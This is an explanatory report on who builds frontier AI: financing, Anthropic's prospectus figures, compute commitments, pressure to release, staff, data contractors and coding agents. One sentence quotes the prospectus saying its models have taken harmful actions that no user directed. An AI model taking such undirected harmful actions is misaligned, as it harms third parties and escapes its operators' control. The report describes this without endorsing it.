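# Who builds advanced AI, and what drives the companies and people who do

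## Which companies build advanced AI, and how are they paid for?

A small group of companies, most of them American or Chinese, builds the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Nearly all of these systems are large language models or grew out of them. Large language models are programs that learn statistical patterns from enormous collections of text and can then answer questions, write software and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A company or company division that trains such models itself is called a developer or lab, and the developers and models at or near the best level reached so far are called "frontier". The best-known products are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini.

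The people who run these companies decide how fast to build, how long to test and when to release. Their incentives are what they or their companies gain or lose by each choice. These include profit, a stake in the company, a secure job, standing among colleagues and the belief that the work matters. Money is the easiest incentive to trace, and it became much easier to trace in October 2026, when Anthropic published its accounts ahead of selling shares to the public.

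### Making a model

Building advanced AI starts with gathering data, which is mostly engineering work. Developers collect text, code and images from the open web, buy licences for some of the rest (OpenAI has one from News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal), and filter out duplicates and junk.

In pretraining, a program runs the model through trillions of words and, after each batch, adjusts billions of internal numbers so that the model predicts the next word a little better. A frontier run occupies tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The main cost at this stage is compute, the industry's word for the computing capacity used to train and run models, and a fairly small team can manage the run.

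Post-training turns a text predictor into a model that follows instructions. Contractors write and rate sample answers, experts set problems in law or medicine, and developers then train the model on tasks whose results software can check. This stage needs far more people than pretraining, and its use of compute has grown.

Before release, staff and outside evaluators test what the model can do, including how people could misuse it. Testing needs few chips compared with training, but it takes specialists and time, which delays sales of a model the company has already built. After release, the company runs the model for its users and pays for the chips and electricity used by each request.

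Outsiders could only guess how compute spending divides between these stages until Anthropic disclosed part of the breakdown. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) puts the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.95 billion. Anthropic spent $2.38 billion of that, about 27%, on serving paying customers and at most another $640 million on free access to Claude. At least $5.93 billion went to training, research and the company's own use of its models. Anthropic does not publish a finer split.

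Universities no longer build AI at this scale because it costs too much. In 2012, three researchers at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, the image classifier that helped start the present boom, on two gaming graphics cards. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). That is about the US National Science Foundation's annual budget for all the sciences it funds. University groups still train smaller models and study the ones that companies release, and many of their graduates go on to work for those companies.

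### Types of developer

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory, and some of its former employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Neither company has a business besides AI to support it in a bad year, so both depend on customers and outside investors. Microsoft has put $13 billion into OpenAI since 2019, according to Verdict's *OpenAI submits confidential IPO filing, timing and terms undecided* (2026), and later backers include SoftBank, Amazon and Nvidia.

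Google DeepMind and Meta's AI division belong to large listed companies that earn most of their money from advertising. The parent company pays for chips and salaries out of its profits from search or social media, and can run AI at a loss for years without borrowing. For Google, a good chatbot is a new product and also protects its search engine from competing chatbots. Outsiders cannot easily tell from the parent company's accounts whether the models cover their costs.

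Elon Musk's xAI belongs to his rocket and satellite company SpaceX, which raised $75 billion when it went public in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). xAI trains its own models and also rents chips to a competitor, Anthropic, which has agreed to pay it up to $120.5 billion for computing capacity into 2029.

Chinese developers have very different backers. Alibaba and ByteDance fund their models from large internet businesses, DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Z.ai began as a spin-off from Tsinghua University. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, a running collection of industry data, six leading Chinese firms together earn about 10% as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Their revenue comes from consumer apps, model access, projects for businesses and governments, licensing fees, and indirectly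 from cloud and advertising sales. The technical gap is narrower than the revenue gap. On Epoch's index of cyber capabilities, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, a model that anyone can download and run, matches the scores of the best closed models from six or seven months earlier.

Europe's main entrant is Mistral, a French company. Weber and Renbarger (2025), in *Frontier Model Competition Is Wide Open as Anthropic Closes the Gap*, called it a national champion for Europe, as Cohere is for Canada. Such firms appeal partly because some governments and companies would rather not depend on American or Chinese suppliers.

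### What the companies earn

Households mostly pay by subscription. OpenAI told investors in November 2026 that ChatGPT had about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5% of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). More than a billion other people use it for free. To earn money from them, OpenAI has introduced a cheaper $8 plan and advertisements. *OpenAI files for IPO* (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026) cites a report that the company expects advertising to be its largest source of revenue growth by 2030.

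Businesses pay for each employee who uses a product, or by the amount of text their own software sends to and receives from the model. Anthropic earns a lot this way, above all from Claude Code, its programming tool. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reported that by the end of September 2026 the company had around 250 customers who had each spent at least $10 million over the previous twelve months, and more than 11,900 who had spent at least $100,000, up from some 950 a year earlier. Its "net revenue retention" was about 900%, meaning existing customers were spending roughly nine times what they had spent a year before.

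Anthropic's figures deserve more trust than most in this industry because they come from a prospectus, which a company must file to list its shares in the United States. The prospectus, on a form called the S-1, sets out the company's finances, its ownership and the risks to investors. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had sent a confidential draft to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. It made the prospectus public on 26 October and amended it on 2 and 10 November. The document has nearly 440 pages and lists 88 risk factors, according to a Barron's article in Mint (2026).

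Investors can sue over a materially false statement in a prospectus, so a company has good reason to get the numbers right. But only the full-year results in a prospectus need an auditor's opinion, and the quarterly results are usually unaudited. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard warning that the SEC has not judged whether it is accurate. The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) found that Anthropic left the table of contractual obligations blank through five confidential amendments and the first public version, and filled it in only on 2 November.

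Anthropic's revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to about $4.6 billion in 2025, and reached $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. The company made its first quarterly operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter of 2026. In the third quarter it had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $16.96 billion (the press reported $16.8 billion before the filing).

Anthropic blamed its swing from profit to loss mainly on $5 billion of short-term compute, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts. But the quarter also included a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching charitable donations, without which the company would have stayed in profit. Its revenue per dollar of compute also worsened, falling from $2.08 in the second quarter to about $1.71 in the third.

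The headline net loss, $104 billion over nine months, is a much less useful measure of the business. About $94.3 billion of it comes mostly from convertible notes, loans that turn into shares. As the company's value rose, so did the value of the shares it would owe the lenders, and accounting rules treat that rise as a loss although no cash leaves the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that Anthropic had raised about $141 billion in its lifetime and still had $131 billion of it. He calls the company profitable. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research Partners, expects any profit to last a quarter or two before losses return, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). Mowshowitz and Goldberg disagree less than they seem to, because serving Claude makes money, with about 85 cents of each dollar left after the cost of running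 it, and the doubt is about the far larger capacity that Anthropic has ordered but not yet received.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company and some existing holders sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion. That was more than the $75 billion SpaceX initially raised, but less than the $85.7 billion it reached after selling extra shares under an option (Israel National News, *From record IPO to market surge*, 2026).

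OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had filed confidentially for a stock market listing, but said it might wait because there were "things we want to do that are likely easier as a private company". It now aims to list in 2027. Until it publishes a prospectus, the public has no audited accounts, and the available figures vary in reliability. Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, said on the record that OpenAI ended the third quarter of 2026 with close to $50 billion in annualised revenue, a measure that scales recent sales up to a full year. Press accounts of an investor presentation, one of them citing an unnamed source, give about $10 billion of revenue for that quarter and an operating loss of $10.9 billion. The newest figure, which has the weakest sourcing, comes from unnamed people who told The Wall Street Journal that annualised revenue was still $50 billion at the end of November,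 nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook for the quarter (report carried by Hindustan Times as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, 2026).

The $10 billion in quarterly revenue is compatible with the $50 billion annual pace. Four such quarters make $40 billion, but when sales are rising, the pace at the end of a quarter is higher than the quarter's average. OpenAI's measure also projects recent usage over a whole year, so a few busy weeks can raise it. If the leaked loss is right, OpenAI spent about two dollars in that quarter for every dollar of revenue, while Anthropic roughly broke even on higher revenue.

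### How much compute Anthropic has promised to buy

Press reports have put Anthropic's long-term commitments anywhere from $417 billion to $901 billion, because they count different contracts at different dates. The $417 billion figure appears in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026). *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (UA.News, 2026), which relays Fortune, gives the length of the agreements behind the $417 billion. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) instead adds up the named contracts. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* carries an earlier total, from a Reuters report on the confidential September draft.

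| Total | Source | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $417 billion | Hoffman and colleagues; UA.News | Future compute and infrastructure leases, which start in 2026–27 and last one to 20 years |
| $518 billion | CNA | Contracts with six partners in the September draft |
| $637 billion | Kahawatungu | Seven named contracts in the October prospectus: Broadcom, SpaceXAI, Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Nscale and Lambda |
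| $782–807 billion | Tom's Hardware | The same seven, plus about $20 billion with AMD and an estimated $125–150 billion of Google-designed chips for 2028–31 |
| $895.4 billion | The National Law Review | All purchase and lease commitments with fixed amounts, as of the 2 November amendment |
| $900.9 billion | Mint | The same measure in the 10 November amendment |

The "roughly $800 billion" in many headlines is the range in the fourth row, which mixes firm commitments with estimates. The $900.9 billion figure, by contrast, leaves out another $150 billion to $175 billion in commitments with no fixed dollar amount. Including them brings the total above $1 trillion. Some of the growth since September is real, since the SpaceXAI contract rose from $84.5 billion to $120.5 billion and the Microsoft contract from $31.4 billion to $44.9 billion.

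### Why the contracts create pressure to release

Anthropic books most of its computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it orders chips for models it has not yet trained and customers it does not yet have. In the September draft, Anthropic either could not cancel about 80% of the total or had to pay for it whether or not it used the capacity. If it uses less than it promised to buy from Google, it must pay Google the difference.

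The size of the obligation is easiest to see as a yearly sum. The November amendment, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reported, puts $451.6 billion of the total before the end of 2030. Counted from 30 September 2026, that is four and a quarter years:

$451.6 billion ÷ 4.25 ≈ $106 billion a year

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, comes to about $68 billion. The average yearly compute bill is more than one and a half times that, and it doesn't include salaries. Anthropic spends about another 19 cents of each dollar of revenue on marketing and fees to sales partners. If that share holds, it needs about $131 billion a year in revenue to cover these costs and the compute, nearly double its present pace.

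About $70.7 billion of the bill is due in the first twelve months, which is close to current revenue, and the rest averages about $117 billion a year through 2030. The company's revenue grew 47% in a single quarter, so it could reach these levels quite soon. If growth stalled, revenue would fall short of the payments, which the company would still owe.

Fixed compute costs affect decisions about when to release a model. If Anthropic had a finished model and its testers asked for two more months, nearly $12 billion of compute payments would fall due in that time on the first-year schedule, and the delay wouldn't reduce the fixed part. Anthropic would lose the extra revenue the new model would have brought in over the old one, and perhaps some customers if a rival launched in the meantime. If compute costs were flexible, the delay would also save money.

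An AI company's sales can respond quickly to how users receive its models. OpenAI's revenue surged after it launched GPT-6 in September, then stayed flat for two months. People who spoke to the Journal said this stall was largely because GPT-6.2 disappointed users. Investors grew more worried about OpenAI's finances. The company has commitments of around $750 billion by the end of the decade and less revenue than Anthropic.

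Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets. This is the most direct link between sales and survival in the published papers, since a missed target could cost Anthropic money it needs for chips. Broadcom, which leases Google-designed chips to Anthropic, offers notes of up to $42 billion towards the rent. The 9% interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash, so a dollar left unpaid grows to about $1.54 after five years. Much of the lending came before the income. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion.

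The pressure may be weaker than these sums suggest. The public terms don't require Anthropic to release a particular model by a particular date, and it can use idle capacity for research or further testing. Once initial periods end in early 2027, Anthropic can leave the SpaceXAI contract on 90 days' notice. The $132 billion in cash it held in September, the $79.4 billion from its listing and another $26 billion from a private share sale would together cover more than two years of the average bill, even with no revenue. Anthropic also reports that customers already want more compute than it has, so a late model would not leave its chips idle.

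Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on the day of the listing that the money strengthened the company's position and that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The cash does make that promise easier to keep for a year or two, but the company's larger bills come due after that.

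### Whose incentives?

Anthropic's need to pay its bills and keep its customers shapes small decisions as well as large ones. It estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, probably including other AI labs that train their models on Claude's answers. That is around $2 billion over nine months, which Anthropic stands to lose if it enforces its rules strictly. As a public benefit corporation, it must weigh a stated public purpose against its shareholders' financial interests, but this status does not change how much it owes Google and Broadcom.

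Investors hold equity, or ownership in a company, as shares or rights to acquire shares. Shareholders can lose only what they paid for their shares, but their possible gain is unlimited, which can make risky plans attractive to them. Lenders earn only interest, so they prefer a borrower that stays solvent. Some of Anthropic's backers have mixed motives. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Amazon took part in the $26 billion private sale, and all of them also supply chips or computing capacity to AI companies, so they can profit from Anthropic's spending even if its shares do badly. Anthropic warned in the September draft that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are its investors, customers, suppliers, distributors and competitors at once, and that their interests "may not be fully aligned" with its own.

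Executives usually own equity too, and their reputations depend on what the company does. Each of Anthropic's seven founders planned to sell about $250 million of shares in the listing, at an assumed price of $74, and they have made non-binding pledges to eventually give away 80% of their holdings. A chief executive who delays a model has to explain lost sales that everyone can see in the next quarter's results, but one who releases a model too early has to explain that decision only if an accident happens.

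Building advanced AI also creates externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people who had no part in the decision. For instance, data centres can require new power lines, and households may end up paying for them through their electricity bills. Anthropic pledged in February 2026 to pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its own data centres. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026), Anthropic was still working out what to do about capacity it leases in existing ones. When a company makes a pledge like this, it takes on the cost itself and so has a reason to keep it down.

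Harm from the models themselves is harder to price. The prospectus warns in its first risk factor that the models have behaved in unintended ways, "including by taking harmful actions that no user or third party directed". A third party harmed by such an action may win damages afterwards, but had no say in the model's release. Externalities can also favour faster development. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that later became curable, argues that AI could bring medical progress sooner, and the patients who would benefit also have no say in the pace of development.

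Staff have pay and careers at stake, and much of their wealth may be in a single company. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026 and 1.77 billion stock options outstanding. Young technology companies commonly pay staff partly in options, which are rights to buy shares later at a price set when the options are granted. The holder gains if the shares rise above that price and can let the options lapse if they do not.

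## Who does the work of building it?

Anthropic's 5,300 employees do only part of the work of building Claude. Contractors write and judge many of the examples Claude learns from, usually for a separate company that sells their work to Anthropic. AI agents also work more hours at Anthropic than its staff do. An agent is a program in which a model works through a task step by step, for instance by writing code, testing it and fixing what fails, while a person checks in occasionally or only looks at the result.

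Employees are the best documented of these workers, partly because investors want to know about them. Most of what the public knows about contractors comes from journalists and academics, and nearly all the figures on AI agents come from companies that sell them.

### How many employees, and where

Anthropic grew from 85 employees to 300 in one year, according to Pasricha in *Pro Weekly*, a newsletter from The Information. That year was almost certainly 2023, since Dario Amodei said in November 2024 that the staff had grown from about 300 to 950 in less than a year, according to Contrary Research, an investor's research arm. Anthropic's prospectus gives about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Headcount rose about 170% in the year to September 2026,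 so the company must have had just under 2,000 employees in September 2025.

Outside estimates of staff numbers can quickly become outdated when a company hires this fast. Palazzolo's organisation chart for The Information, *Anthropic*, put the company's staff at around 3,000 in May 2026. If that was right, Anthropic hired about 2,300 people in the next four and a half months, more than its entire staff the previous autumn. More likely, the estimate was already out of date.

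OpenAI had 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year, according to *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026* in The Indian Express. Reuters could not verify the numbers, which came from two unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times. Most of the new staff were to work in product development, engineering, research and sales.

AI staff are harder to count at the large companies. Alphabet, Google's parent, had about 183,000 employees at the end of 2024, but its annual accounts have no separate line for Google DeepMind. SpaceX, which owns xAI, has about 22,000 employees, including those who build its rockets and satellites, according to *Mỹ*, a Vietnamese article in Tiền Phong that relays CNN's reporting.

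| Company | Employees | Date | Where the number comes from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | about 940 | End of 2024 | Prospectus, in IBTimes UK |
| Anthropic | around 3,000 | May 2026 | Outside estimate by Palazzolo |
| Anthropic | 5,300 | 30 September 2026 | Prospectus, in IBTimes UK |
| OpenAI | 4,500 | March 2026 | Unnamed sources, in The Indian Express |
| OpenAI | 8,000 (planned) | End of 2026 | Unnamed sources, in The Indian Express |
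| SpaceX, including xAI | about 22,000 | 2026 | CNN, in Tiền Phong |

These companies have small workforces for the money involved. Anthropic's revenue per employee over the twelve months to September 2026 was $6.6 million, compared with $3.2 million at Meta and $2.5 million at Google, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*. The comparison somewhat favors Anthropic because revenue per employee excludes supplier costs, and Anthropic's largest is compute. In the third quarter, it spent $1.7 billion on personnel, including stock awards, and nearly six times as much on compute and infrastructure.

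Anthropic's staff work mainly in San Francisco, as Tiền Phong's article notes, while SpaceX's are spread across Texas, California and Florida. Nearly 80% of consumer use of Claude, however, came from outside the United States in September 2025, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic to triple overseas workforce as AI demand soars beyond US* (2025), and Anthropic planned that year to triple its international staff, with more than 100 new jobs in Dublin, London and Zurich. By June 2026 it had 12 offices, including some in Japan, South Korea, India and Australia, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic looks to set up shop in Singapore*.

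A foreign office can be small, though. OpenAI's UK arm averaged 110 staff in 2025 (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). Jobs abroad also often involve selling or supporting a model trained elsewhere. Anthropic's four openings in Singapore in June 2026 were for an accountant, two product support specialists and an economist.

### What employees do

Anthropic's researchers study their own company as an early case of what AI may do to other workplaces. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) draws on the company's employment records, usage data, surveys and interviews with 17 employees. The researchers found that technical staff fell from 61% to 56% of the workforce over a year, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. The number of technical staff grew, but sales, finance and recruitment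 grew faster.

Applying those shares to the prospectus's headcounts gives an estimate of roughly 1,200 technical employees at Anthropic in September 2025 and 3,000 a year later, an increase by a factor of about two and a half. The rest of the staff roughly tripled, from under 800 to about 2,300. Most of Anthropic's employees are still technical, but more than four in ten do something other than build the technology.

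Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI regularly publishes how many researchers, engineers and salespeople it employs. The nearest substitute is the job listings on their careers pages. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, groups by function the jobs that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind were advertising in early March 2026. For OpenAI and Anthropic, it also compares the mix of jobs with that of a year earlier.

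| Share of open jobs | Anthropic, a year earlier | Anthropic, March 2026 | OpenAI, a year earlier | OpenAI, March 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales and related work ("go-to-market") | 17% | 31% | 18% | 28% |
| of which helping customers adopt AI | 5% | 11% | 11% | 17% |
| Research | no figure given | 12% | no figure given | 7% |

Sales had become the largest category of job openings at both companies. The fastest growth was in technical sales jobs such as the "forward deployed engineer", who works with customers to fit the model into their software. Denain and Hutcheson take this as a sign that customers struggle to make full use of what they have bought. Google DeepMind advertises almost no sales jobs because Google's existing sales force handles Gemini. A lab inside a big company can therefore look more focused on research than an independent one, even if their products are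 similar.

The table counts job openings, so it doesn't describe the companies' staff. OpenAI had about 700 openings, based on the 21 connected with its own chips, which made up 3% of its list. That same month, it reportedly planned to add 3,500 people by December. Denain and Hutcheson point out that one listing can lead to ten hires or to none. A team with 20 openings may be large and growing, or it may not exist yet. Companies may also recruit well-known researchers by approaching them directly, which would make their careers pages understate research hiring.

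Epoch AI has since built a daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's job postings, last updated on 25 November 2026. Unlike a single snapshot, the archive can show when a job appears and how long it stays up, but it doesn't show who took the job.

Careers pages are more useful for showing how many kinds of work go into a model. Anthropic wanted a mechanical engineer to direct cooling design for data centres that outside firms build for it, and three lawyers to negotiate data-centre contracts. OpenAI wanted people to work on a portable device with a camera, and both OpenAI and DeepMind were hiring for work on robots. OpenAI and Anthropic each listed ten jobs selling to American government bodies. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* found a similar variety in China. DeepSeek wanted someone to help run a data centre in Inner Mongolia. Z.ai leaned towards selling to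 businesses, while MiniMax and Moonshot leaned towards consumers.

Junior workers' share of Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, and since early 2025 their share of its technical staff has fallen from 21% to 14%, Financial Express reports. In the company's survey, around a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they were hiring less because of AI.

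Most of the managers, then, did not report hiring less for this reason, and Anthropic already preferred experienced people before its agents could do much. Amodei said in November 2024 that "talent density beats talent mass" and that the company focused on hiring senior people from top companies and theoretical physicists who learn fast. AI has probably strengthened this preference, but the hiring figures alone can't separate AI's effect from that of the earlier preference.

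### Who the employees are

There is little public information about the demographics of the staff. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes a regular breakdown by age, gender or country of origin. Google, Meta and Microsoft used to publish yearly diversity reports, but Wired reported in November 2025 that all three had stopped. Those reports covered whole workforces, so they showed little about the AI divisions. American employers with 100 or more staff have long had to report sex and race by job category to a federal agency, so the companies do hold some of this information, but the agency keeps each company's figures confidential. In Britain, employers with at least 250 staff must publish the gap between men's and women's pay. OpenAI's UK arm, with 110 people, was too small in 2025 for the rule to apply.

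AI researchers in general can serve as a rough proxy for the people who build advanced AI. The Global AI Talent Tracker, which the think tank MacroPolo updated in 2024, covers researchers who had papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Among those working in the United States, 38% earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. Stanford University's AI Index for 2024 found that about 71% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went into industry in 2022, up from 41% in 2011. Interface, a Berlin think tank, estimated in 2024 that women made up about 22% of AI professionals worldwide and under 14% of those in senior executive jobs.

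It is uncertain how closely lab staff match these averages. Frontier labs publish less than they used to, so fewer of their staff may appear among conference authors. Those authors are also researchers, while much of a lab's staff works in software engineering, sales and recruiting. The figures for PhDs and first degrees are several years old, and most of today's lab employees have joined since then.

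Two sources give a partial picture of the staff at AI companies. In a 2025 study for Stanford's Hoover Institution, Zegart and Johnston traced the careers of about 200 researchers named on DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had never left China to study or work. In July 2025 Deedy Das, a venture investor, posted a leaked list of 44 members of Meta's new "superintelligence" team. If the list was accurate, half of them came from China and three-quarters had doctorates. Both sources cover elite researchers, not the wider workforce.

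Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025) describes leaders from several kinds of career. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, was a theoretical physicist at Johns Hopkins University. Mike Krieger, then the chief product officer, co-founded Instagram. Rahul Patil, the chief technology officer, came from the payments company Stripe, and Daniela Amodei, the president, worked in campaign politics before technology. Their backgrounds show how the company combined a research group with managers from established consumer and software firms, though eleven executives are too few to represent its 5,300 people.

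Age is the biggest gap in the data. The shrinking share of juniors doesn't necessarily mean the staff is older, because "junior" describes a job level, and a physicist who changes careers at 40 can be a junior engineer.

### Data workers and expert contractors

Most people who prepare training data don't work for the labs. According to Denain and Hutcheson, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind advertised no dedicated jobs for human labellers in March 2026, while xAI had 27 openings for people to work on such data in-house. The other three also use human labelling on a large scale, but they tend to outsource it or keep the hiring out of public view.

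Intermediary firms connect AI labs with data workers. Sama, based in San Francisco, ran labelling offices in Kenya. Scale AI and Surge AI recruit people in many countries to write and rate answers online, Mercor specialises in matching labs with professionals, and GlobalLogic has supplied raters to Google. A lab gives the intermediary instructions and receives finished data. The workers are often self-employed, and neither they nor the public can easily tell which company a task is for.

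*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI's paper on a forerunner of ChatGPT, describes the basic job in unusual detail. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelance site Upwork. They wrote example answers to users' requests, and OpenAI trained its model to imitate them. The contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to the same request. OpenAI used these rankings to train a separate program, called a reward model, to score any answer, and then adjusted the language model to produce answers that score highly.

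The scores come from a simple rule. For two answers A and B, the reward model predicts that a rater will prefer A with this probability:

P(A preferred) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the scores are equal, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is 50%. If A scores one point more, it is about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions match the raters' choices as closely as possible. The formula has no term for truth or usefulness, so if hurried raters tend to choose longer or more confident answers, those answers get higher scores, and the language model learns to write that way. Even careful raters working from the same instructions agreed on only about 73% of comparisons in OpenAI's study.

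Pay for this work varies widely. The best-known case at the low end is OpenAI's contract with Sama. Workers in Kenya read and labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, violence and self-harm to train a filter to recognise such text. Billy Perrigo reported in Time in January 2023 that they took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work. Sama said the $12.50 also had to cover its buildings, benefits and supervisors. Workers told Perrigo they had to get through 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, but Sama said the number was 70.

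Google's raters in the United States earned far more than that, though less than many office workers. Varsha Bansal reported in The Guardian in September 2025 that GlobalLogic paid general raters from $16 an hour and paid raters with specialist knowledge $21.

Professional work pays even better. Mercor said in October 2025 that its contractors, including doctors, lawyers and bankers, earned over $85 an hour on average, and that it paid out more than $1.5 million a day to a pool of over 30,000 people. Those figures imply about 17,600 paid hours a day, or some 35 minutes per person, so most of the pool must do little or no paid work on a given day. A contractor therefore can't predict much about a year's earnings from the hourly rate. Demand for specialists has grown because models now handle simple requests well, and it often takes a lawyer to say what a good answer to a hard legal question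 contains.

Intermediaries commonly bind their workers to secrecy. For *Inside the AI Factory* (2023), Josh Dzieza interviewed annotators in several countries who worked on projects with code names. They were told not to discuss the work, and many did not know what system they were training. The labs have commercial reasons for this secrecy, since task instructions reveal what a company thinks its model does badly and what it plans to sell next, and an intermediary may serve several rivals at once. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale AI for about $14.3 billion, and OpenAI and Google then reportedly began moving work elsewhere.

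Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the working conditions or the quality of the data. Most accounts of this work come from people who broke the rules, had already left or spoke anonymously. These people may have had worse experiences than most workers.

### How pay and deadlines affect the data

A worker who earns a fixed sum for each task has a reason to hurry. Suppose a task pays $5 and checking an answer properly takes 20 minutes. A worker who takes the full 20 minutes earns $15 an hour, while one who takes 10 earns $30. The intermediary can reject bad work, but it has to pay for the time spent finding it.

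Experiments support part of this reasoning. In *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"* (2009), Mason and Watts paid people on Amazon's crowd-work site different rates to sort images and solve word puzzles. Higher pay led people to do more tasks, but not to do them better. However, people paid for each completed puzzle did better work, for less money, than people paid for each word they found. Quality therefore depends on what the employer rewards, and raising the rate for a badly chosen unit of work may only increase the amount of poor work.

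Hurried workers can also give their tasks to an AI. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) asked 44 crowd workers to summarise medical abstracts. They estimated from keystrokes and the style of the text that between 33% and 46% of the workers had used a language model. A lab that pays for human examples may therefore receive AI-generated ones, quite possibly from a competitor's model.

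Time limits are less well studied. Bansal spoke to a Google rater whose time for each task had shrunk from 30 minutes to 15. In those 15 minutes, the rater had to read about 500 words, check the facts and give a rating, so a plausible error could easily slip through. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found that raters missed more factual errors when an answer had an assertive tone, and a short deadline leaves less time to check such answers.

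None of these experiments used a frontier lab's own raters, and labs have ways to limit the damage. They can send the same task to several people, mix in questions with known answers and drop workers who do badly. Training tasks that software can check need no rater. Outsiders can't judge whether all this is enough, because the labs don't publish their error rates.

### What AI agents do

Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, according to Mint's report on the prospectus. Google says AI writes 75% of its code. Both companies supplied their own figures, and both sell coding tools, so high figures also help them advertise.

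The numbers measure who produced the text of the code, but firms calculate them in different ways. Google's researchers explained in 2024 that, for an earlier figure, they had divided the number of characters engineers accepted from AI suggestions by the total of those characters and the ones engineers typed by hand. They left out copied and pasted text. A company that counts whole contributions, or includes code written by agents without anyone typing alongside, would get a different share for the same work.

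The share of code written by AI also doesn't measure how much human work AI has replaced. If engineers write as much code as before and agents add nine times that amount, the AI share is 90%. Much of the new code may be tests, small internal tools or experiments that someone runs once and deletes. The prospectus also states that the average Anthropic engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If both figures use the same units and Claude wrote 90% of that output, the remaining 10% would be 4.5 times an engineer's entire daily output in 2024. People don't suddenly write code that much faster, so the two figures probably measure different things.

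Other output has grown less than code. Between December 2025 and May 2026, commits (saved batches of code changes) per engineer at Anthropic rose about fivefold, contracts processed per legal employee about threefold, and deals closed per salesperson 1.7-fold, according to Financial Express. Revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year, though rising demand for Claude surely explains much of that.

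The best evidence that agents caused some of the rise in code comes from tracking individual engineers. The Anthropic team compared 192 engineers who adopted coding agents with 74 who did not during the same period, and found that the adopters' code output rose sharply afterwards. Comparing each engineer with their own past removes differences in skill between engineers. But the company did not assign the tools at random, and an engineer may well adopt an agent just when a project needs a lot of new code.

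In March 2026, the agents that employees direct began to work more hours than the employees themselves. By August they worked about six hours for each human hour, and in the research departments the ratio was 19 to one. These ratios don't measure the agents' share of the work, because one employee can run several agents in parallel, some of them on attempts that fail, and an agent's hour has no fixed value compared with a person's.

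Epoch AI estimates that coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers, priced at what an outside customer would pay, was recently doubling about every month. This measures how much the researchers used the agents, not how much they benefited. The growth can't continue for long, since doubling every month means multiplying by about 4,000 in a year.

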